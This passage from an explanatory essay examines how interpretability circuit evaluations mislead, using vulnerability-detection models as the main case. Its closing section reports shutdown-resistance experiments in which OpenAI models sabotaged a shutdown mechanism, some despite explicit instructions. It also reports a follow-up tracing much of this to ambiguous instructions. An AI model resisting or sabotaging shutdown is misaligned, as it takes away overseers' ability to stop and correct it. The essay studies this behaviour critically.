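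An agent can also produce better evidence than a label by finding an input that triggers the fault. Nong and colleagues point out that such an input demonstrates that the program can reach the fault, at least in the tested setup, whereas a label is only a claim that the function is vulnerable.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. These were the totals on November 2, 2026:

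| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That is strong evidence of an ability to find flaws, but the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates because Anthropic prioritized the candidates rated most severe. The confirmed findings also include flaws others had already reported and bugs maintainers are unlikely to fix. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review.

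*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, is more critical. It counts 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and only 217 findings marked as fixed in the public part of the ledger. It also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The duplicates reduce the number of new discoveries, but a flaw that someone else also found is probably real. The figures for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, are stronger evidence against the claimed accuracy. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, curl's maintainers judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

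Anthropic's models account for only a small part of the increase in disclosed vulnerabilities. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. The group's monthly count of disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

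It is harder to say how many of these flaws AI found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. This is probably an undercount, because many CVE records may not mention the tools the finder used.

Current models can therefore find flaws when they have the program and can test it. A circuit study that gives a model one function and records one verdict does not examine that ability. An agent may find a flaw only after many separate model calls, using what it learned from earlier runs of the program, so an explanation would have to cover those steps too.

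## Why do the usual circuit tests not catch a missing behavior?

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's output is preserved. Because this compares the circuit only with the model it came from, a circuit that exactly reproduces the verdicts of a model that cannot find flaws gets a perfect score, even though the circuit cannot find them either.

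### The faithfulness formula

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(model) − m(ablated))

Here m is the chosen metric, usually the average difference between the logits of two competing answers. The intact model scores m(model), the model with everything outside the circuit ablated scores m(circuit), and the model with every component ablated scores m(ablated). A ratio of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's score, and 1 means it recovers all of it.

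Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They also compute it with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact, and call the result completeness. Completeness should be close to 0, because little of the score should remain without the circuit.

The invented numbers below show what the ratio leaves out. The metric is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong answer. The fully ablated model scores 0.

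| | Model's score | Circuit's score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is usually right | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.9 |
| Model is usually wrong | −3.00 | −2.70 | 0.9 |
| Model barely performs, circuit A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Model barely performs, circuit B | 0.05 | −0.05 | −1.0 |

The first two circuits are equally faithful, although one belongs to a model that consistently prefers the wrong answer. Some versions of the test don't use the right answers at all. For example, the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues measures only how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's.

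A faithfulness measure that leaves out the fully ablated score can also give an empty circuit a perfect score. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) defines faithfulness as 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M), where F(M) is the model's performance and F(C) is the circuit's. If performance means accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task, a guessing model and an empty circuit both get 50%, so the formula gives the empty circuit a faithfulness of 100%.

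### Dividing by almost nothing

Circuits A and B in the table each differ from the model by 0.10, less than the 0.30 in the first two rows. Their ratios are extreme because the model's score is so close to the fully ablated model's score.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports this in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to choose between singular and plural verbs. For one sentence, faithfulness was 0.267 away from 1 with a circuit of 31 connections, but around 80 away with a larger circuit. The largest distances usually came from sentences where the model barely preferred one verb form. On those sentences, the gap between the circuit's output and the model's tended to be smaller than elsewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the extreme values to the division used to compute faithfulness, not to bad circuits.

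The score can be unstable even when the behavior is well established. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for a few individual sentences. When they ablated connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence also gave a much higher result than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

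An extreme ratio can be a sign that there is little behavior to explain, but the ratio can also look ordinary when there is no behavior at all. The simplest safeguard is to check the model's own score first. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), for instance, leaves out one task for GPT-2 small because the model "barely performs" it.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers sometimes discard the examples a model got wrong before they look for a mechanism. Mueller and colleagues do this in one of their benchmark's two tracks. This makes sense when the model can do the task, because its errors may come from some other process. But if the model is guessing, filtering out its errors makes it look as if it can do the task.

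Suppose a model guesses at random whether each of 1,000 functions is vulnerable, and half of them are. It gets about 500 right, and the researchers keep only those. They then ablate a component that affects the model's answers but has nothing to do with vulnerabilities.

| | Kept | Discarded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy before ablation | 100% | 0% | 50% |
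| Accuracy if ablation reverses 20% of verdicts at random | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy if ablation replaces every verdict with a new coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy on the kept functions starts at 100%, so it can only go down, and almost any damage looks like the loss of an ability. Restoring the component's activity brings accuracy back to 100%, which makes the component look even more important. But across all 1,000 functions, the ablation has no effect on accuracy.

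The filter also hides a problem that the faithfulness formula could otherwise reveal. If the model is guessing and is right half the time, with a logit difference of +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, its average over all the functions is 0. Faithfulness is then undefined if the fully ablated model also scores 0. After filtering, only the correct guesses remain, so the average is 1, and a circuit that reproduces those guesses has a faithfulness of 1.

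How much harm this does depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model knows some of the answers to two-option questions and guesses the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so it has as many lucky guesses as errors. If its accuracy is a, then

share of correct answers that are lucky guesses = (1 − a) / a

At 60% accuracy, two-thirds of the kept examples are lucky guesses. The share falls to 11% at 90% accuracy and to under 1% at the 99.3% that GPT-2 small reached on the name task. Lucky guesses are also rare when the model has to produce an answer such as a two-digit sum, so filtering is much safer then than on yes-or-no questions. Researchers who filter can repeat the ablation on the discarded examples. If accuracy rises on those as much as it falls on the kept ones, the component was not supporting an ability.

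### Explanations of random networks

An explanation is not evidence of a behavior if the method would return one even for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) makes this argument using a well-known case from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

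The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of held-out reviews better than chance.

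Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still gives different words different activations, so the average activation for a sentence depends on which words it contains. The probe can then learn which words go with praise, much as word counts were enough to predict labels in BigVul.

A fairer comparison is therefore between the trained network and many random copies of it. The paper turns this into a test:

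p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Researchers trained probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences, using trained BERT and 100 random copies. With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, compared with 0.048 for 20. Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

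Other methods have the same problem. The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features when they applied sparse autoencoders to random transformers. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into a larger set of features, most of which are inactive at any one time. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits, including in random networks.

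The concern predates circuit research on language models. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, called for explicit null hypotheses after problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found that many of these maps looked nearly the same after all the network's weights were replaced with random ones.

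### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that researchers often group together. The examples here apply them to flaw detection.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on the particular sample | A component correlates with flaws in one sample but not in the next |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | Researchers look for a small circuit, but the computation is spread over most of the network |
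| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits reproduce the same verdicts |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another | A circuit reproduces the verdicts, and researchers say that it detects flaws |

A missing behavior usually belongs in the last row, because faithfulness measures only agreement with the model's verdicts.

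The same mismatch can affect the label given to a single component. Earlier researchers had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, a "previous-token" head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked the head on 150 examples of more varied text and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them.

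### Hypothesis tests for six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed stricter tests for circuits and applied them to six from the literature.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
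- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers built into small transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
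| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last four circuits may still be useful despite these failures. Shi and colleagues found that the circuits for names and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the same model's connections. They could also remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit and half of those from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so both circuits were larger than necessary.

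Removing a circuit was a poor test on its own. Shi and colleagues replaced activity with activity from a similar prompt, and this did less damage on these two tasks when they replaced it throughout the model than when they replaced it only in the circuit.

These tests are much more demanding than a single faithfulness score, but they would not reliably catch a missing behavior either. If a model and its circuit both guessed, each would outscore the other about half the time, and the circuit would pass the equivalence test. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real difference.

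### Different circuits for one function

A simple example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why a faithful circuit may not be the only one. Suppose a network has an input X that is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If researchers set either part to 0, the network still gives the right output using the other. A alone, B alone, and both together are therefore perfectly faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. Forcing a part to 1 when X is 0 does distinguish the circuits. If A is forced to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every such result.

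In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reported a similar pattern in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Each sequence had five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers made one dataset for each of four word-frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a control dataset that sampled words by their natural frequency. They drew each dataset three times and ran Conmy and colleagues' algorithm on every draw for every model, which gave 75 circuits.

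The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger. To check whether these differences reflected specialization, the researchers tested each circuit on words from the other bands. The connections found in only one band improved performance across all of them. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also indicated that the models processed rare and common words in the same way.

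To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The method found different circuits for the two rules, and those circuits behaved differently. The frequency experiment could still have missed an advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and it did not examine individual features inside components.

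In many studies, researchers run a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

On the verb task, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no connections, and concluded that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates. They may be right, but the low overlap doesn't establish it, because the copying circuits also differed without computing different things. Testing each circuit on the other group's sentences would give better evidence. Similarly, finding separate circuits for vulnerable and safe code would not show that a model distinguishes the two.

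### What random-weight controls leave out

One reply is that better statistics solve most of these problems. Researchers can correct for multiple tests, compare the trained network with random copies, and report how much a circuit varies between samples. These steps take little effort, often need no retraining, and would have prevented many of the false discoveries in random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends them but calls removing such artifacts "a low bar".

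A trained network can pass all of these checks while using a shortcut. For example, a network trained on PrimeVul might have learned only that longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable.

| Check | Likely result for the network that uses length |
|---|---|
| Correction for multiple tests | Passes, because the relation between length and the labels is strong |
| Comparison with random weights | Passes, because untrained networks tend to give nearly every function the same verdict |
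| Comparison with networks trained on shuffled labels | Passes, because shuffling removes the relation between length and the labels |
| Faithfulness | Passes if the circuit contains the components that track length |
| Ablating the circuit | Passes, because accuracy falls to chance |
| New functions from the same dataset | Passes, because vulnerable functions there are also longer |

All of these results would be real, even though the network has only learned to flag long functions. Random weights are a null model for a network that has learned nothing, but this network has learned the wrong thing. Random networks can expose some shortcuts in probes, as they did with sentiment, because a probe can learn from any information that survives the random layers. They are less useful for testing a trained model's own classifications.

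A better null model for flaw detection would be a network trained on the same functions with their statements in random order. It could still learn from length and word counts, but it would have much less information about whether a check comes before the operation it protects. If it matched the original network's accuracy and had an equally faithful circuit, neither the accuracy nor the faithfulness would be evidence that the original network detects flaws.

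The choice of contrasting input can also expose the shortcut. Wu and colleagues compute faithfulness from the change in the model's output between two inputs. Suppose the network's logit for "vulnerable" minus its logit for "safe" is 2.0 on a long vulnerable function and −1.0 on a short, unrelated benign one. The change is 3.0, and a circuit that tracks length can reproduce it. If the contrasting input is instead a repaired version of the same function, with comments removed to keep the length equal, the logit difference might be 1.9. The change is then only 0.1, which leaves almost nothing for a flaw-detection circuit to reproduce. Readers can see this if researchers report the change in the full model's output alongside the faithfulness ratio.

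## What does a published vulnerability-detection circuit show when these checks are applied?

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, May 2026) describes a circuit for vulnerability detection in Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google with 26 layers. The paper concludes that the model mainly recognizes signs of safe code and calls a function vulnerable when it finds none. It does not report how often the model's verdicts were right, but readers can calculate this from the ablation results.

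### What the researchers did

They had the model classify 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half labeled vulnerable and half safe. To find the attention heads that matter, they compared the vulnerable functions the model flagged with the safe functions it cleared. They measured how concentrated each head's attention was, using the largest attention weight and the entropy, which is higher when attention is spread over many tokens.

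All five top-ranked heads had more concentrated attention in safe functions than in vulnerable ones. Head 2 in layer 5, ranked first, focused on a few tokens in safe functions but spread its attention widely in vulnerable ones. The researchers call these heads "safety detectors" and suggest that they respond to patterns such as boundary checks.

They also searched the multilayer perceptrons for neurons that were more active on vulnerable code, and picked out 20 in layer 7. For one function with an out-of-bounds write, they used Circuit Tracer to map how the model's active units influenced each other and the verdict. Of the 9,944 units they examined, 1,597 were active, or 16.1%. Their abstract describes this as 16% of the model's capacity, but a count from one function can't establish how much of the model the task needs.

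Finally, they ablated layers, neurons and heads. Without layer 11, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged fell from 100% to 6%. Without the 20 neurons in layer 7, it fell to about half. In a separate patching experiment, they inserted the average activity from safe functions while the model processed vulnerable ones. This changed the verdict most often at layer 14, in over 45% of cases.

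These interventions are good evidence that the components affect the model's verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one model and a small sample, and they released their data and analysis scripts.

### Working out the model's accuracy

The starting figure is 100% because the researchers ran the ablations only on functions the model had classified correctly. The counts below are inferred from their published percentages; the researchers did not report them.

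A percentage of a small group can take only certain values. If the model still flags 5 of 83 functions, the share is 6.02%, which is the figure reported for layer 11. The other percentages also fit a group of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions.

| Ablated part | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared | Both classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% (23 of 83) | 94.6% (210 of 222) | 76.4% (233 of 305) |
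| Layer 7 | 19.3% (16 of 83) | 63.1% (140 of 222) | 51.2% (156 of 305) |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% (16 of 83) | 96.9% (215 of 222) | 75.7% (231 of 305) |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% (5 of 83) | 64.9% (144 of 222) | 48.9% (149 of 305) |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% (42 of 83) | 94.1% (209 of 222) | 82.3% (251 of 305) |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% (51 of 83) | 95.1% (211 of 222) | 85.9% (262 of 305) |

Four of these 18 percentages are 0.1 percentage points higher than the values calculated from the fractions. Rounding first to two decimals and then to one would produce exactly these four differences. Given that the sample has only 236 functions in each class, no other pair of group sizes fits all the figures.

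If the 305 functions are all the ones that the model got right, its verdicts on the full sample were as follows.

| | Labeled vulnerable | Labeled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 83 | 14 |
| Model clears it | 153 | 222 |

- Accuracy is 305 / 472, or 65%.
- Recall is 83 / 236, or 35%.
- Precision is 83 / 97, or 86%.
- F1 is (2 × 83) / (2 × 83 + 14 + 153), or 0.50.

Gemma's accuracy is far above the 50% expected from random guessing, and with 472 functions, luck is not a plausible explanation. Its F1 is lower than the 0.67 a program would get by always answering "vulnerable", but higher than the 0.29 expected from flagging functions at random at Gemma's rate of 21%. Gemma's verdicts therefore carry some information about the labels, although it missed almost two-thirds of the vulnerable functions.

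The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers ablated the model on all its correct answers or only some. If they used a random sample, the true accuracy would be only a little higher. The model could have correctly cleared at most 236 safe functions, so the 222 in the table would be at least 94% of those it cleared correctly. If the 83 vulnerable functions were also 94% of those it flagged correctly, the full number would be about 88, and accuracy would be about 69%. This estimate doesn't hold if the researchers chose the functions in some other way, such as by length. Rerunning their scripts on all 472 functions would show the true accuracy.

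The precision of 86% applies only to a balanced sample. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, Gemma would flag about 244 of the 695 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test split and 1,496 of the 25,216 benign ones, so its precision would be 244 / 1,740, or 14%. The false-alarm rate is based on only 14 wrongly flagged functions, and its 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 9.7%. Precision could therefore be from about 9% to 21%.

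### Comparison with length and word counts

Bian and colleagues tested two trivial classifiers on PrimeVul's full test split. One used only token counts and flagged the longest functions. The other used the frequencies of names and symbols. The table compares their results with the figures inferred for Gemma. The last two columns show the results of applying each predictor's flag rates to a balanced sample and to PrimeVul's test split.

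| Predictor | Vulnerable functions flagged | Benign functions flagged | Accuracy on a balanced sample | Precision at PrimeVul's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b (inferred) | 35.2% | 5.9% | 65% | 14% |
| Length only | 31.7% | 4.8% | 63% | 15% |
| Names and symbols | 35.3% | 3.6% | 66% | 21% |

Gemma's figures are almost the same as those of a rule that only measures length. The differences mean little because the 95% interval for the share of vulnerable functions Gemma flags runs from 29% to 41%. Weissberg and colleagues similarly found that code metrics match several larger code models on this dataset.

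As with GPT-4o, the comparison isn't entirely fair to Gemma, because Bian and colleagues used PrimeVul's labels to set the length rule's threshold and to train the other classifier. The 472 functions may also differ from the full test split in length or type of flaw. Because of the tie, Gemma's accuracy is no evidence that it uses anything beyond length, though the tie doesn't prove that it uses length.

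Wrong labels can't account for most of the missed flaws. Ding and colleagues hand-checked samples from each of PrimeVul's two labeling rules and judged 86% and 92% of the vulnerable labels correct. Even if 14% of the 236 vulnerable labels (33 functions) were wrong and Gemma correctly classified all 33 as not vulnerable, it would still have missed 120 of the remaining 203.

Missing context may be a better explanation, but it also casts doubt on the 83 correct flags. When the function alone doesn't determine whether there is a flaw, the model can flag it correctly only by estimating how likely a flaw is or by memorization.

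### What the ablations changed

Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the model without layer 11 as effectively blind to vulnerabilities, while its recognition of safe code stayed relatively robust. Assuming every answer was either "vulnerable" or "safe", the ablated model flagged 5 of the 83 vulnerable functions (6%) and 78 of the 222 safe ones (35%). These counts don't fit a model that could no longer tell the classes apart, which would flag both at about the same rate, or one that fell back on "safe", which would flag almost nothing. The total of 83 flags was the same as before the ablation, but the flags had shifted largely to safe functions.

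Removing a whole layer may also have damaged the model so badly that some of its answers were neither "safe" nor "vulnerable". If, regardless of the code, it answered "safe" 65% of the time, "vulnerable" 6% of the time, and something unusable otherwise, it would score 65% on safe functions and 6% on vulnerable ones, as in the table. Reporting how many answers were unusable would distinguish these two explanations, but under either one, the low score on vulnerable functions would not reflect a specific loss of the ability to detect flaws.

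The results for layer 10 and for the 20 neurons are easier to interpret. Removing them changed many "vulnerable" verdicts to "safe" and few the other way, so they seem to push the model toward answering "vulnerable". These results don't show what activates them. If the neurons are as active on the 14 false alarms as on the 83 correct flags, and much less active on the 153 missed functions, then their activity tracks the model's verdict, whether or not the function has a flaw.

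The paper's main conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ablation of head 2 in layer 0, one of its five top-ranked safety detectors. If the model flags a function as vulnerable when such heads detect no signs of safety, then removing one should make the model flag more safe functions and keep flagging the vulnerable ones. Instead, 32 of the 83 vulnerable functions lost their flags, and only 11 of the 222 safe functions gained one.

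The ablation method could cause this result. If the researchers replaced the head's activity with its average over all the functions, that average would contain some of the signal for safe code, which could push vulnerable functions toward "safe". A better test would be to patch the head's activity from a vulnerable function into the model while it processes a safe one. If the head signals safety, the model should then flag the safe function more often.

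### Could longer functions produce "safety detectors"?

Function length could explain the difference in attention even if Gemma's heads don't detect safe code. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on them.

An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to. Suppose that it favors one token, such as the opening bracket, 100 times as much as any other. With n tokens, the weight on the favored token is

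largest weight = 100 / (100 + n − 1)

| Tokens | Largest weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 1,001 | 0.09 | 6.6 |

The head does the same thing in both functions, but in the longer one its largest attention weight is much lower and its entropy is more than twice as high. By the researchers' measure, its attention is therefore far more concentrated in the short function. If the safe functions in the sample are shorter, this head would appear to detect safety even though it only detects a bracket.

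Safe functions in PrimeVul tend to be shorter than vulnerable ones, and the way the researchers chose functions for the comparison could widen that gap. They compared vulnerable functions that Gemma flagged with safe functions that it cleared. If Gemma tends to flag long functions, these two groups differ in length more than vulnerable and safe functions do in PrimeVul as a whole.

Length could also affect the counts of active units. Some of the counts are larger than the number of units in a layer, so they must be totals over all the tokens in a function. A longer function will then have a higher count even if the model processes each token the same way. The researchers report 70% more activity for concurrency flaws, which involve the timing of simultaneous operations, than for memory flaws, and infer that concurrency flaws need more computation. But the sample had only 9 concurrency flaws,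 and the difference could arise if those functions were about 70% longer.

The length hypothesis also fits the ablation of head 2 in layer 0, because under that hypothesis the head does not signal safety. Results from other models offer some indirect support. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, reports that language models' F1 rises with function length in C, C++ and Java. A tendency to flag longer functions could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because flaws are easier to spot in longer functions or because a larger share of long functions are vulnerable.

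There are two good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The 472 functions may not follow the pattern in the full dataset, for example if the researchers left out functions that were too long to process. The safe functions may even be longer than the vulnerable ones if many of them are fixed versions of vulnerable functions, and the hypothesis would then predict the opposite of what the researchers found. The first step is therefore to compare the lengths of the safe and vulnerable functions they used.

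The head's attention might also peak sharply on real boundary checks, as the researchers suggest. Listing the tokens at those peaks for all 222 safe functions would show how often this happens. If most peaks fall on brackets or the first token, the heads need a different name.

### How to control for length

Matching functions by length, as Bian and colleagues do, would suit this case. They compare a vulnerable function with a benign one only if their lengths differ by no more than about 5%. With this matching, the length rule ranks the vulnerable function higher only 50% of the time. CodeBERT still does so 67% of the time, so length doesn't explain all of its ability to separate the two classes. If the same matching removes the gap in attention between safe and vulnerable functions, it also removes the main evidence for safety detectors.

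Matching doesn't remove every shortcut. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on the activations of 67 models and tested whether each probe scored the vulnerable version of a function above its patched version. The probes depended largely on code that patches typically add, rather than on the flaw itself. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used word frequencies. On 125 pairs where the patch had removed code, the median fell to 55%.

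Other controls could separate the explanations for Gemma's circuit.

| Control | If the heads and neurons recognize safe or flawed code | If another explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated comments to short safe functions | Attention to safe patterns and the verdicts stay much the same | Attention spreads out, and the model may flag more of them |
| Add a check that does not fix the flaw | Attention focuses on the check, and "safe" verdicts become more common | Attention spreads out because the function is longer |
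| Ablate random sets of 20 neurons in layer 7 | The model keeps most of its flags | It loses about as many flags as with the chosen 20 |
| Choose components on half of the functions and ablate them on the rest | The effects are about the same size | The effects shrink, because the choice partly fitted chance |
| Compare vulnerable functions with fixed versions of equal length | Attention and verdicts change with the fix | Both versions get much the same attention and verdict |

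The added check is the most informative of these about the heads, because the two explanations predict opposite changes in attention. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a flaw from the model by adding irrelevant checks. Researchers could try this with the false fix for `save_name`, `if (strlen(input) >= 64) return;`. If this line makes the heads focus and the verdict change to "safe", the heads respond to code that looks like a check. That behavior would be real and worth explaining, but the heads would be reacting to the appearance of safety, since the function is still vulnerable.

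Researchers should repeat the random neuron ablation many times, using neurons about as active as the original 20, because removing very active neurons may do more damage regardless of what they represent. Ablating the original 20 removed 41 of the 83 correct flags. If none of 99 random sets removed as many, the p-value would be 0.01. That would show that the chosen neurons matter more than others for the verdict, but neurons that respond to long functions could pass the same test.

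Only the comparison with fixed versions tests directly whether the verdict depends on the flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran this comparison on 1,000 pairs with gemma-2-9b-it, a model in the same family as Gemma-2-2b with about four times as many parameters. Its verdicts favored the right version in only 50% to 52% of pairs, counting ties as half. Gemma-2-2b might still do better with a different prompt or on different functions. If it doesn't, there is no flaw detection on such pairs for a circuit to explain, even if the neurons and heads pass every other test in the table.

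## How does the same check apply to deception, self-preservation and other alarming behaviors?

In vulnerability detection, researchers have a score and ask whether it shows that the model has the ability. With alarming behaviors, they usually have undisputed evidence of what happened, such as a transcript in which a model edits the script that would have shut it down. The doubt is about whether the behavior is described correctly, because calling it "self-preservation" is a claim about why the model did it.

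For behaviors such as deception and self-preservation, the baseline is a mundane explanation rather than a trivial classifier. If ambiguous instructions, role-play or confusion would have produced the same behavior, the behavior is not evidence of an alarming motive. To tell which explanation is right, researchers change something that should affect the behavior under only one of them.

### Palisade's shutdown experiment

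The best-known case comes from *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), a study by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. The researchers gave models simple math problems. Partway through, a message announced that the computer would be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

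Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that is shut down cannot finish its problems. The researchers then wrote four clearer prompts, all telling the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The strongest added that this instruction should take priority over any other. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests despite being told to allow it with the task unfinished.

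They also tested for a survival motive. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" reduced resistance in o3 but not in other models. Warning the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again" raised resistance in every model tested. That fits a survival motive, but the researchers thought the models had probably recognized the warning as fiction. A model playing an AI threatened with death might behave the same way.

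### Changing the instructions

Later that month, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the same behavior in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request math questions one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third question came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. They ran 1,000 trials of each version described below.

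| Version | What the researchers changed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing; the instructions did not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning | The model may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Clear priority | Allowing the shutdown overrides every other instruction, and the model should keep requesting questions | 100% |
| Higher stakes | As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
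| No conflict | Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The 7% is less alarming than it looks. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than an immediate request for the next question as a failure. In most of the failed runs, Gemini tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the scripts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also noticed that it sometimes stopped issuing commands because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The clear-priority prompt corrected that misunderstanding too, so the stated priority may not explain all of the rise from 84% to 100%.

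Gemini's written reasoning supports the mundane explanation. In every run where Gemini failed to comply after the warning, the reasoning cited a need to finish the task or avoid losing progress. In 89% of these runs, the reasoning also expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of failures under the original instructions.

The version without a conflict is the most informative control. It keeps the shutdown and removes only the interference with the task, so a model with a strong preference to keep running should still have resisted. The control could have missed a mild preference, because an instruction might outweigh it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this. They conclude that the environment is too confounded to provide good evidence of self-preservation, and they don't claim to have ruled it out.

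### What remained after the clarification

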